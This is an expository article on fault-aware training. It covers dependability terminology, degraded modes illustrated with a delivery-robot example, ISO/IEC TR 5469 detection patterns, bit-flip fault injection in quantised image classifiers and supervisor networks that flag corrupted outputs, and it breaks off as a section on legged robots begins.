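# Fault-aware training: teaching AI systems to recognise their own faults and continue in a degraded mode

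## What a fault is, and what it means to run in a degraded mode

Fault-aware training methods expose a machine-learning model to faults while it learns, so that it copes with them in use. The faults can be flipped bits in a chip's memory, dead motors, lost sensors or software tools that return errors. Some methods aim only to keep the model's output correct. Others also teach the model to recognise that something is wrong and change what it does, for instance by driving more slowly or handing the task to a person. The vocabulary comes mostly from two older fields, dependable computing and control engineering. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) complained that the neural-network literature used its key terms inconsistently and often inaccurately.

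### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) sets out the definitions that much of computing now uses. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces close equivalents from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electronic systems meant to keep equipment in a safe state. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform its function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the unit stops performing its function or operates in some way other than required.

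If a car's fuel float sticks at the half-full position, the stuck float is the fault. While the tank really is half full, the gauge is correct and nobody can find the fault by looking at the dashboard. As the tank empties, the gauge still reads half when only a tenth is left, and that discrepancy is the error. The driver passes the last filling station and the engine stops on the motorway, which is the failure.

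Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the steps in this chain. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and causation makes one system's failure a fault in the next system. If the car was carrying parcels, for example, its failure is a fault in the delivery round. The chain can also stop at any step. If the car's owner fills up every Friday, a stuck float may never strand anybody.

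Kulakov and colleagues restrict "fault" to hardware problems, such as a broken connection inside a network, and treat noisy input separately as a question of robustness. That definition is too narrow for a robot or a software agent, because a dead camera or a crashed web service lies outside the network but still leads the system to act wrongly. For these systems, a fault is better defined as a defect or abnormal condition in a part of the system, or in something it depends on, that can lead to wrong behaviour. Such faults may be permanent, transient (occurring once and vanishing), or intermittent (coming and going at irregular intervals).

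### Fault tolerance and graceful degradation

Suppose ten servers share a website's traffic and one fails. If the other nine can carry the whole load, visitors notice nothing, and the site has tolerated the fault. If the site instead answers a tenth fewer requests, it has degraded gracefully, because the loss is in proportion to the damage. Kulakov and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. A fault-tolerant network still meets its specification, while a gracefully degrading one loses accuracy in a controlled way as the fault worsens.

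A third possibility is that the nine servers overload and crash one after another. Kulakov and colleagues warn that a neural network can do something similar, maintaining its performance through a limited number of faults, then abruptly losing it past some threshold. A test with too few faults to reach the threshold would not reveal this.

Graceful degradation describes how performance falls, whereas a degraded mode is a reduced way of operating that a system enters because of a fault and in which it still meets certain stated conditions. A lift that detects a fault, travels to the nearest floor and opens its doors has a degraded mode, but its performance does not decline gradually. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent as its memory decays has degraded gracefully without entering a degraded mode, and its users may never learn that it has become less accurate.

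### Masking, recognition and the two schools of control

Suppose the car has a second fuel float, and the gauge shows the lower of the two readings. If one float sticks at half, a full tank will read as half, but the gauge will still be correct below that level. This arrangement masks the fault, because the driver can still see the tank run low but nothing in the car registers that a float has stuck. If the second float also sticks, the driver has no protection and no warning. A gauge that compared the two floats and lit a lamp when they disagreed would recognise the fault. Designers of early computers already faced this choice. The Czechoslovak machine SAPO, from 1951, took a vote among redundant memory units, which masks a bad unit unless something also records which unit was outvoted.

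Control engineers distinguish between passive and active fault-tolerant control. In *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis*, Jiang (2003) describes the passive kind as a robust controller with a fixed structure, designed with the faults considered in advance, and the active kind as a scheme with explicit fault detection. In the active scheme, according to Rotondo, Nejjari and Puig, a fault detection and isolation module identifies the fault, and the control loop then adjusts to meet its objectives with as little loss of performance as possible. The loop may switch to a control law that the engineers computed beforehand or compute a new one while the system is running.

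A passive controller makes no diagnosis, so it reacts without delay and cannot misdiagnose a fault. But its single set of rules has to suit the healthy machine and every fault on the list, so the rules become more cautious as the list grows. An active controller can fit its response to the fault, but it depends on a correct and timely diagnosis, and reconfiguring for the wrong fault may do more harm than carrying on. Unlike a passive controller, it can also miss a fault or report one that isn't there (a false alarm). When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. If a fault occurs on one trip in 10,000 and the detector raises a false alarm on one healthy trip in a hundred, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and operators will soon stop believing the alarms.

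The boundary is less clear for learned controllers. A network trained only to produce good output under faults, not to report them, may still form an internal signal of which fault is present and use it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, because the training method alone is not enough to tell.

### How to define a degraded mode

Developers have to define degraded modes before they can train a model to enter them. This means listing the faults, stating what the system can still do under each, grouping the faults that need the same response, and then giving each resulting mode an entry condition, permitted actions, guarantees and an exit condition.

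The first step has a counterpart in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards bodies published in January 2024 and that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It recommends a fault model, which is a simplified catalogue of what can go wrong. Engineers build the catalogue by going through the system one element at a time and identifying how each can fail. They can use HAZOP, a method that applies guide words such as "no" or "less" to every element. The resulting catalogue is complete only at the level of detail the engineers chose. The other three steps are a reconstruction of what a usable definition has to contain, not the wording of a standard.

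As an invented example, a delivery robot runs on pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. It has one forward camera and four wheels, each driven and braked by its own motor. The guide words give "no image" for a failed camera, "less image" for mud or scratches on the lens, and "other than the present image" for a frozen camera that keeps sending the same frame. A wheel can lose its motor and roll freely, or it can jam. Two motors on the same side can also fail at the same time.

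For the second step a little arithmetic helps. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 1 metre per second squared, full speed calls for about 1.9 metres. A clean camera that picks out a person at 6 metres leaves plenty of room. If mud cuts that range to 1.5 metres and the robot must halt at least half a metre short, only 1 metre remains for stopping, and the formula then allows a speed of exactly 1 metre per second. With one dead motor the robot can still steer, but it climbs ramps poorly and loses about a quarter of its braking. With a jammed wheel, or with both motors gone on one side, it can no longer hold a line. With no camera, or a frozen one, it can move but has no means of detecting what is in front of it.

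In the third step, there are only two responses to these six faults. The system should drive more slowly if it has a muddy lens or a single dead motor, and halt for any other fault.

| | Slow mode | Stop mode |
|---|---|---|
| Faults covered | Muddy or scratched lens; one dead motor | Dead or frozen camera; jammed wheel; two dead motors on one side |
| Entry condition | Image sharpness below a set level for one second, or a motor that draws no current on command | No new frame for 0.3 seconds; identical frames while the wheels turn; a wheel that stands still at full current; two dead motors on one side; any abnormal reading that fits no listed fault |
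| Permitted actions | Drive at up to 1 metre per second on level pavement; begin no road crossing | Brake, hold position, switch on the lights, message an operator |
| Guarantees | Halts at least half a metre short of a stationary person or object | Stays where it halted and reports its position |
| Exit condition | A full minute of sharp images, or a motor that passes a test at standstill | Release by a person after inspection |

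The modes in the table may not be safe when faults occur together. Suppose the lens is muddy and one motor is dead. Either fault alone calls for slow mode, but with three-quarters of its braking the robot needs 1.17 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. It halts a third of a metre from the person instead of half a metre, so the guarantee fails even though every entry condition worked as intended. Lowering the limit to 0.9 metres per second for this combination restores the guarantee, but only if somebody has anticipated the combination.

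Stop mode can itself be dangerous. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines fail-safe behaviour as a transition to a safe state that keeps damage as low as possible, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can simply switch off. It adds that in systems with no direct user, the transition must suit the operating state. If a delivery robot's camera fails halfway across a road, the robot can stop in traffic or move slowly, without vision, for the last three metres while sounding a buzzer. Choosing between these options requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which can't be made just by diagnosing the camera. Robotaxis that stop when something goes wrong pose the same problem on a larger scale.

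Exit conditions tend to get the least attention. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), on automating telecommunications networks, describes a monitor that hands control to a trusted system when the AI fails and returns it when the AI recovers. It notes that the speed and smoothness of the changeover can raise significant technical problems. For this reason, the robot's exit conditions are slower than its entry conditions. Otherwise, the robot would switch between modes every few seconds when its lens was close to the sharpness threshold.

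### Detection and switching in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 is guidance and imposes no requirements. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe it as an initial guide with gaps where it makes no recommendations, and say that no standard on the matter exists yet. A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is meant to contain the worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

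The report offers three architecture patterns and regards any one of them as sufficient. In the first, a detector switches from the model to a back-up function designed without AI when conditions become unsafe. The back-up may be another controller or simply power-off. In the second, a supervisor limits the model to a safe subset of actions. In the third, several models run in parallel and vote. When Egawa and Mariani presented the draft in November 2022, voting was the option for cases where neither a back-up nor known limits existed. The published list omits this order of preference. In the delivery robot, stop mode is a back-up, and the speed limit in slow mode is a supervisor's constraint. Voting would help the robot little because all the models would depend on the same camera.

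The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes three ways to detect a fault. A detector can compare the input with the training data, although simple limits on each input are unlikely to expose gaps when the input has many dimensions. It can check the output against a boundary or a second model. It can also use signals from inside the model, such as the strength of neuron activations or a measure of uncertainty. The report warns that a model's confidence needs careful calibration, because classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

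For systems that move, the report also requires the detector to decide while the system can still reach a safe state. The robot in the table fails this requirement because it takes one second to confirm a splash of mud and may still be travelling at full speed during that time. At that speed, it needs 1.9 metres to stop but can see only 1.5 metres ahead. A designer could shorten the confirmation time and accept more false alarms, or lower the robot's normal speed.

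Two of the report's terms can mislead. It calls this detect-and-switch arrangement "passive (diverse) redundancy", whereas a control engineer would class it as active. It also uses "fault-aware training" narrowly, for training that models predictable disturbances, such as hardware errors, so that a network masks specific faults on its device. In the report, recognising faults is the job of a monitor, which may itself use AI if the developers can justify its independence from the model it checks.

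The report gives much less space to what happens after detection. It lists types of intervention among the points for developers to consider, but its clause on architecture has no template for defining a mode and its entry and exit conditions. Research has had a similar gap. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most studies of machine-learning monitors do not investigate what the system should do after the monitor raises a flag. The survey cites the neural simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues, which switches from a high-performance learned controller to a simpler safe one. It explains that this idea transfers badly to vision because even a simple controller has to know where things are, which is hard without machine learning. Complex systems that rely on cameras often default to returning control to a human driver or braking hard.

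### Fault injection, and faults that training did not include

Fault injection means producing faults on purpose, in testing or in training. Kulakov and colleagues describe a basic version in which the experimenter sets randomly chosen connection weights in a network to zero, to simulate broken connections, and plots performance against the number broken. The method gives clean results for single faults but is much weaker for several at once, because their effects interact, so adding up the individual losses does not predict the total.

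In training, the engineer draws a fault f at random for each example, with "no fault" among the possibilities, applies it to the model or its input, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss

L(M_f(x), y)

where M_f(x) is the output of the faulty model on input x and y is the target. Almost everything depends on the target. If y is the normal correct answer whatever the fault, training rewards masking. A second output that has to name f makes it reward recognition. And if y changes with the fault, so that the target under mud is "slow down", the model learns a degraded mode, and the person who wrote those targets has defined it. In reinforcement learning, where a reward takes the place of targets, the model may find its own fallback within whatever the reward permits.

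Kulakov and colleagues, who studied small networks with one hidden layer, state that faults during learning make a network more resilient later because they spread information more evenly over its weights, leaving fewer connections that the whole network depends on. This explains why injecting faults during training can also help against faults somewhat different from those in the training set, but it gives no reason to expect help against a fault that works in a wholly different way.

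How far a model copes with unseen faults therefore depends on what "unseen" means. The three grades used here are a working division, not an established scale:

- New severity: the robot trained with motors at half power or more, and now one delivers a fifth.
- New place or combination: training covered the front motors and a rear one dies, or mud and a dead motor arrive together.
- New kind: the camera bracket works loose and tilts the view, when training covered only motors and dirty lenses.

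The third case is the hardest for the robot. The frames arrive on time, are sharp and change as the wheels turn, so they meet none of the entry conditions in the table and don't trigger even the catch-all for abnormal readings. The grades also depend on how finely the fault model distinguishes faults. A model with one entry for "wheel trouble" would count a jammed wheel as a new severity of a dead motor, although a locked wheel needs quite different handling from the free-rolling wheel that a dead motor leaves. A claim that a system generalises to unseen faults therefore means little unless the reader knows which faults it trained on and how the fault model described them.

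### A model as judge of its own faults

An outside monitor usually does not know the truth against which to check a system's output. *Meets Expectations*, by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, examines this problem in automated driving. Scratches on a lens lower the rate at which the perception system finds pedestrians, which delays detection and makes the car less safe, yet there is no outright failure for anyone to investigate. The monitor cannot count the pedestrians the system missed, because its count comes from that system. If the system finds four people on a stretch of road where eight to ten were expected, the cause may be a bad lens, parked vans or chance. If the scratches appear just as the weather improves, the better light can hide their effect on detection.

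Their own remedy works outside the model. It checks detections in hindsight, for example whether a camera that found a person at 10 metres had also detected them consistently at 20. It also uses a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to weigh rain, contrast and noise. In one diagnosis, the network traced a low detection rate to a lens or signal-processing problem, but only after the engineers specified that the rain was within limits and the lens had no heavy scratches.

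The model itself has more information. Its activations may differ between mud and rain in ways that never reach the output. It also has the history of its own commands, so if it commands a turn and the view doesn't shift, that could be evidence of a fault. An outside monitor could read the same activations, as TR 5469 suggests, but its builders would first have to work out what they mean. A model trained with labelled faults can learn this while it learns its task. This is a reason to try such training, but it doesn't show that the training works.

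The argument against self-monitoring is that the fault may be in the part that does the monitoring. When the robot's camera freezes, a self-check that relies on the current frame uses the same stale picture as the driving software and detects nothing wrong. Corrupted memory can alter the weights that produce the fault report. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) observes that loss of function is typically easier to detect than erroneous function. This also applies to self-reports, since it is easier to notice that reports have stopped than that an "all well" report is wrong. The paper also explains that in current aviation practice the monitor and the back-up take on the safety requirements of the whole arrangement, so the requirements for the complex function they guard can be weaker. A network that monitors itself would have to meet the strict requirements on its own.

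Flehmig and colleagues avoid the problem in their system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The AI forecasts how a leak will spread, while a separate emergency shutdown uses conventional logic and works independently of the AI. A fault in the AI's monitor may therefore trigger unnecessary action, but it does not compromise safety. The delivery robot could use part of this design. A timer outside the network would detect when a camera stops sending frames, but detecting mud on the lens probably requires the network's own signals.

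## Image classifiers on chips whose memory is corrupted

A classifier with corrupted memory can keep giving wrong answers on schedule. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), engineers ran an image classifier on a commercial chip in a proton beam to simulate radiation in space. At one point, the classifier put 39 images in a row into the same class, though none of the test images belonged there. The answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the monitors that checked whether the system was running reported no anomaly. A timer like the one suggested for the delivery robot's camera would also have missed this fault.

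Most research masks the corruption by training the classifier to give the right answer despite it. A newer approach adds a small second network that learns to recognise when the corruption has caused a wrong answer.

### What a flipped bit does to a number

A charged particle passing through a memory cell leaves a trail of electric charge. If there is enough charge, the cell switches from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which radiation engineers call a single-event upset. The cell still works afterwards, so writing the correct value again fixes the error.

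In a neural network, the flipped bit may belong to a weight (one of the numbers the network has learned) or to an intermediate value passed between layers. Small chips often store both as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. Suppose a chip stores a weight of 0.20 as the integer 20, with a scale factor of 0.01. In binary, 20 is 00010100. Flipping the last bit changes the integer to 21 and the weight to 0.21, which hardly matters. Flipping the second bit from the left, which is worth 64, gives 84, or a weight of 0.84. The leftmost bit is worth −128, so flipping it gives −108, or a weight of −1.08.

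To compute one output of a layer, the chip multiplies many pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in a 32-bit register called the accumulator, because the sum can be too large for 8 bits. Suppose the sum is 1,500. It fits into the lowest 11 bits, and the other 21 bits are zeros. If a particle flips the second bit from the left, the sum becomes 1,073,743,324. The chip then scales the sum back to 8 bits, say by dividing it by 64, and limits it to the range from −128 to 127. The result is 127 instead of 23. A flipped bit can change an 8-bit weight by just as much, but only two of the weight's eight bits can change it by 64 or more, while 20 of the accumulator's 32 bits can change the final result by that much.

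Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a chip register by register to compare the effects of bit flips. In a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25 per cent of flips in the accumulator changed the answer, while flips in the 8-bit registers rarely did. The accumulator also holds its contents for longer while the sum builds up, so particles have more time to hit it. For a network with more redundancy, the figure on the same digits was only about 2.5 per cent. It rose to 30 per cent for a version of that second network trained on colour photographs, which it classified correctly only 70.8 per cent of the time. Jonckers and colleagues think that a less accurate network has less margin for error, so a smaller numerical disturbance can change its answer.

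### Training through the damage

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to withstand many bit flips at once. They trained MobileNetV2, a compact network, on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a small network with two convolutional layers on handwritten digits (MNIST).

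The method starts by quantising the network, which means rounding its numbers to the integers that the chip will use:

x̂ = s · clamp(round(x/s), −128, 127)

Here x is the original number, s is the scale factor, and "clamp" limits the result to the range that fits in 8 bits. Between the rounding and the multiplication by s, the value is an 8-bit integer, so the software can flip one of its bits as a particle would. Before each forward pass (one run from image to answer), the software picks a set number of bits at random across the network. It flips them when the pass reaches them, so it can also damage intermediate values that exist only briefly.

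Training then compares the answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights as usual. Each pass damages different bits, so the network can't learn to work around a fixed set. The loss can only fall if the weights reach values at which few bit flips affect the answer much.

Without faults, the networks trained in this way were as accurate as conventionally trained ones. As the number of flips grew, the accuracy of both kinds fell towards 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. But the fault-aware networks could tolerate more flips before their accuracy dropped by 1 per cent. MobileNetV2 could tolerate three times as many as its conventional counterpart, and the MNIST network over 50 per cent more.

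The test was favourable because Vinck and colleagues trained each network with the same number of faults they used to test it. The results therefore don't show how a network trained with 100 flips per pass would perform with 1,000, which would be a known fault at a new severity.

The researchers also left out the most dangerous bits. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators and biases (constants that each layer adds to its sums) produced such large values during training that the calibration of s became unstable, so they assumed that the hardware protects these parts, as well as the circuits that control the order of operations. They ignored cases in which one particle flips several bits. A chip for this network would still need some radiation-hardened circuitry, though less than a fully hardened chip.

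Earlier work suggests how such training affects the weights. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, compared an ordinary network with one whose training penalised large weights. The penalised network's weights varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 instead of 0.45. When they set half the parameters in the fully connected layers to zero, the penalised network kept an accuracy of 85 per cent, while the ordinary network's fell to 54 per cent. This agrees with Kulakov and colleagues' point that a network is more resilient when its information is spread evenly over the weights.

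Fault injection seems to have a similar effect. In *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022), the hardened network's weights were on average about half the size of the original's.

### Which faults to train on

The name "fault-aware training" goes back at least to *FAT* (2020), by Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues at the chip maker Xilinx. Others had already trained small networks with values stuck at zero. Zahid and colleagues extended the idea to heavily quantised image classifiers and to values stuck at any level. They modelled a broken processing unit rather than flipped bits in memory. Such a fault can make a whole channel (one of the feature maps that a layer passes on) take the same value everywhere.

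Researchers inserted extra layers into the network that, with a set probability, replaced channels with a constant during training. This worked best when only one such layer was active in each round. They then tested a fault in every channel in turn and recorded the worst result. For a network with 1-bit weights on CIFAR-10, a single stuck channel could lower the accuracy from 84.6 to 50.8 per cent. After fault-aware training, the worst case was between 81 and 82 per cent, and the accuracy without faults had risen slightly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, another network's worst case improved from 22.8 to 49.9 per cent.

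Fault-aware training can also save hardware. Engineers who protect a circuit by voting among three copies may triplicate only the most critical channels. To keep the worst-case error of one network below about 14 per cent, they would have to triplicate 278 channels after ordinary training but only two after fault-aware training.

The same experiments included a test of faults that were absent from training. Dropout2D is a common training technique that sets random channels to zero, originally to stop networks from memorising their training data. Networks trained with it also withstood channels stuck at other values, including 7 and 15, and in four of five networks the worst case was better than with fault-aware training. Zahid and colleagues were surprised that training on zeros was enough for these larger faults, and did not explain why it was.

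The result was different for faults that corrupt the same pixel in all channels, which a broken connection between layers can cause. Dropout2D trains a network with missing channels and never produces this pattern. In one network, worst-case accuracy under such a fault was 64.9 per cent after ordinary training, 82.5 per cent after Dropout2D and 86.6 per cent after training on stuck pixels. Dropout2D therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement that training on stuck pixels gave, but in another network it gave only about a third.

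Cavagnero and colleagues argue that single bit flips are the wrong faults to train with for graphics processors (GPUs), because one hardware fault in these chips tends to spread and corrupt a line or block of values in a layer's output. They found that injecting single flips into that output had no visible effect on training. Instead, they based their faults on particle-beam measurements and detailed circuit simulations, and increased the size of the errors as training went on. They trained the networks only on block errors but tested them on single-value and line errors as well.

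Fault-aware training on its own helped very little in their experiments, because the corrupted values distorted the statistics that the network uses to normalise its layers. The training became effective only after they capped each layer's output at 6 and moved this cap ahead of the normalisation. With all three changes, the share of injected faults that caused wrong answers on CIFAR-10 fell from 37.5 to 3.7 per cent. In a more realistic test, which injected faults at the level of machine instructions, the hardened network gave almost no wrong answers after single bit flips. Larger random errors still caused some, but only about a tenth as many as before on CIFAR-10 and about a third as many on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

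In that test, faults altered the final scores about as often in the hardened network as in the original, but they changed the chosen class much less often. When a fault altered only the scores, users of either network still saw the right class and had no sign of the fault.

The design of the network can matter as much as the training. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (2026) compares two networks for detector chips when random bits of their input are flipped. With about 10 per cent of the bits flipped, training on such flips raised the accuracy of a conventional quantised network from 36 to 46 per cent, and that of a network built from logic operations from 47 to 72 per cent. The input format may explain part of this gap. The conventional network takes 8-bit numbers, in which flipping a high-order bit does great harm. The logic network takes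 1,400 bits that each record whether a measurement passed some threshold, so each bit has little effect.

### Bits that stay stuck

A memory cell that is permanently stuck at 0 or 1 keeps that value whatever is written to it. In *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training*, Biswas, Singhal and colleagues (2025) train the network to work around such cells. Suppose a 4-bit weight can take the values 0 to 15, and the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0. The weight can then only be 0 to 3 or 8 to 11. If its ideal value is 6, the nearest available value is 8, and training has to adjust other weights to compensate for the difference.

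Leaving out a scaling factor for each layer, the training loss is

L = L_class + λ · Σᵢ min_q [ vᵢq · (wᵢ − q)² + (1 − vᵢq) · Δ ]

L_class is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets how much the second term counts. For each weight wᵢ, that term uses the nearest permitted level q. The number vᵢq is 1 if the weight can reach that level with its stuck bits and 0 otherwise, and Δ is a penalty large enough to rule out unreachable levels. Every four rounds, the program also moves the affected weights to their nearest reachable values.

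A 3-bit version of VGG-13 reached 92.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of its weight bits stuck, and 92 per cent with 20 per cent stuck. These results are 0.7 and 1 percentage points below those of the full-precision network. A 4-bit ResNet-18 reached 67.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with 10 per cent of its bits stuck, a loss of 2.3 points.

These fault rates are very high, but unlike the others, this method has the advantage of a complete map of the broken bits, given by the values vᵢq. Somebody has to test each chip and then train a network for it, and the map is out of date if another cell fails later. Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026), in *STAR*, try to do without a map. They record the healthy network's typical activations for each class and, after the damage, retrain the surviving weights to reproduce them. They report gains approaching 60 per cent over ordinary retraining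 on the damaged chip.

### A second network that recognises wrong answers

These methods all change the classifier, but Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, leave it unchanged and train a small second network, the supervisor, to check its answers. They object that fault-aware training requires engineers to retrain and revalidate the whole classifier, which uses a lot of energy and may reduce accuracy. Engineers can add a supervisor to a classifier that has already passed its tests.

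An image classifier computes a score for every class before choosing one, and these scores follow patterns. In a digit classifier, for instance, an image of a 7 normally also gets fairly high scores for 1, 3 and 9, and its lowest score for 6. When Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped one bit in such a network, it misread a 5 as a 7, but the score for 6 was among the highest. A supervisor trained on the usual pattern for a 7 can use this mismatch to detect an error.

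To make the training data, they picked a random parameter, converted it to a 16-bit number, flipped one bit, converted it back and ran an image through the classifier. They used only images that the intact classifier gets right, so every wrong answer in the data is the result of a flipped bit. Half of the training examples are scores from corrupted classifiers that gave a wrong answer, a quarter are from corrupted classifiers that were still right, and a quarter are from intact ones. In nine in ten of the corrupted examples, the flipped bit was in a weight, and in the rest it was in a bias. There are 800,000 examples for each of two classifiers trained on ImageNet and 172,000 for each of three trained on CIFAR-10. The supervisor has only 0.3 to 1.1 per cent as many parameters as the classifier.

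The labels count a corrupted classifier as healthy if it still gives the right answer, so the alarm indicates a wrong answer rather than a flipped bit. A flip that does no harm on the current image stays in memory, where it may cause a wrong answer on a later one.

On examples held back from training, the supervisors judged between 90 and 96 per cent of the answers correctly:

| Classifier | Correct judgements | Wrong answers missed | False alarms on right answers |
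|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S (ImageNet) | 96.4% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 94.3% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 (CIFAR-10) | 93.3% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| MNASNet (CIFAR-10) | 93.3% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Small (CIFAR-10) | 89.7% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

The two ImageNet supervisors had far fewer false alarms. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest this is because these supervisors receive 1,000 scores for each image instead of ten, which gives them more of a pattern to use.

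### Many flips after training on one

Every corrupted example in the training data had exactly one flipped bit. Cano-Páez and colleagues then tested the supervisors on the same fault at new severities, using 13 flip rates from one bit in 100 million to one in 100. ResNet-50 has about 25 million 16-bit parameters, so the lowest rate flips about four bits and a rate of one in a million flips about 400.

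The results were uneven. The table gives the change in the supervised system's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with its accuracy without flips:

| Classifier | 1 bit in 100 million | 1 bit in a million | 1 bit in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −1.0 | +18.0 | −1.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | −1.6 | −16.2 | −85.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | +0.2 | −9.8 | −3.8 |
| MNASNet | 0.0 | −4.2 | −13.3 |
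| MobileNetV3-Small | −0.1 | −10.9 | −1.7 |

With a few bit flips, all five supervisors did about as well as before. When one bit in a million was flipped, ResNet-50's supervisor improved and the other four got worse. At one in 10,000, two of those four had largely recovered. Cano-Páez and colleagues explain the improvements by saying that heavier corruption breaks the patterns more visibly.

There may also be a simpler reason. If a classifier is so badly damaged that nearly all its answers are wrong, a supervisor that always raised the alarm would be right nearly every time. Supervising a less damaged classifier is harder because some of its answers are still right. The results for ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV3-Small fit this explanation, since both did worst at the middle of the three rates in the table, but MNASNet lost more at one in 10,000 than at the middle rate.

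The figures also leave out every run in which the classifier's output was infinite or not a number. Cano-Páez and colleagues excluded these runs because a simple filter can catch them. EfficientNetV2-S fell to zero because it had no valid outputs left to judge. That zero understates how well a real system with such a filter would recognise these failures, although the filter would be detecting them, not the supervisor. The high scores of the other supervisors apply only to the outputs that remain.

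The tests covered only damaged parameters, so they give no evidence about bit flips in the accumulators, which Vinck and colleagues also had to leave out.

### How many alarms are real

Half of the answers in the balanced test were wrong, but hardly any are in normal operation, so a larger share of alarms is false. Suppose a corrupted parameter causes one wrong answer in every 1,000 runs of the classifier. In a million runs, ResNet-50's supervisor would catch 923 of the 1,000 errors, but it would also raise false alarms on 3.8 per cent of the 999,000 other answers, or about 38,000. Only about one alarm in 42 would be real. The figure would be one in 28 for EfficientNetV2-S and one in 132 for MobileNetV3-Small.

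If the engineers also harden the classifier so that it makes only a tenth as many errors, an even smaller share of alarms would be real, about one in 410 if the supervisor's rates stay the same. The system would still be safer, because fewer wrong answers would get through.

One error per 1,000 inferences is a convenient assumption, and the true rate may be far lower. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google's engineers put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam and counted one uncorrectable error in its main memory for about every 44 rad of absorbed radiation. A well-shielded chip in low orbit receives about 150 rad a year, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), so it would have three or four such errors a year. These errors halt the program, so they are noticed. The chip's logic and on-chip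 memory were more sensitive, and corruption there was mostly silent. On the ground, Cavagnero and colleagues put the rate at one error per GPU every three to four years. A classifier that handles 40 images a second makes more than a billion inferences a year, so even a few errors a year would be far fewer than one per 1,000 inferences.

However, a flipped weight stays flipped until something overwrites it. At 40 images a second, a flip that goes unnoticed for an hour affects 144,000 inferences. The share of wrong answers therefore depends on how often the system reloads its parameters as well as on the radiation. The errors also come in runs, like the 39 identical answers in the proton beam, so a designer could have the system react only to several alarms in a row. But successive frames from a camera look alike, so false alarms may come in runs too.

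The classifier's ordinary mistakes also complicate the count. An intact ResNet-50 misclassifies about 19 per cent of ImageNet images, and the supervisor's training excluded all of these. If the supervisor raised an alarm on just a fifth of them, the total number of alarms would nearly double.

Whether it is acceptable for only one alarm in 42 to be real depends on how disruptive the response is. Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the parameters and running the image again. The engineers choose this response in advance, and the supervisor only triggers it. If it works, the system returns to its nominal mode and needs no degraded one. With ResNet-50, about one inference in 26 would trigger a reload, so the classifier would run about 4 per cent more inferences and copy some 50 megabytes of parameters at each reload. Running three copies of the network and taking a vote would add more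 than 200 per cent to the computation. A satellite that photographs farmland can easily tolerate the delay of a reload, but a spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing may not be able to. If each alarm stopped a vehicle, 41 of every 42 stops would be unnecessary.

Reloading also requires a clean copy of the parameters in protected storage. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) extends fault-aware training so that a network does not need this copy. The training adds a penalty that makes the weights and activations depend on each other in a simple way, so that a program can reconstruct damaged weights from intact ones. The program must first locate the damaged weights, and an alarm from ESupNNet would not identify them because it indicates only that an answer is wrong.

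A reload cannot repair a stuck bit, because the cell cannot hold the correct value. If the same image sets off the alarm again after a reload, the cause may be a stuck bit, an ordinary mistake by the classifier or another false alarm. The supervisor's output does not distinguish between them.

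## Four-legged robots that lose a motor

If a walking robot's motor fails in mid-stride, the robot has to change how it walks within a fraction of a second or it may fall over. It cannot fix the fault by reloading its parameters and trying again, as a chip with a flipped bit can when it classifies an image.

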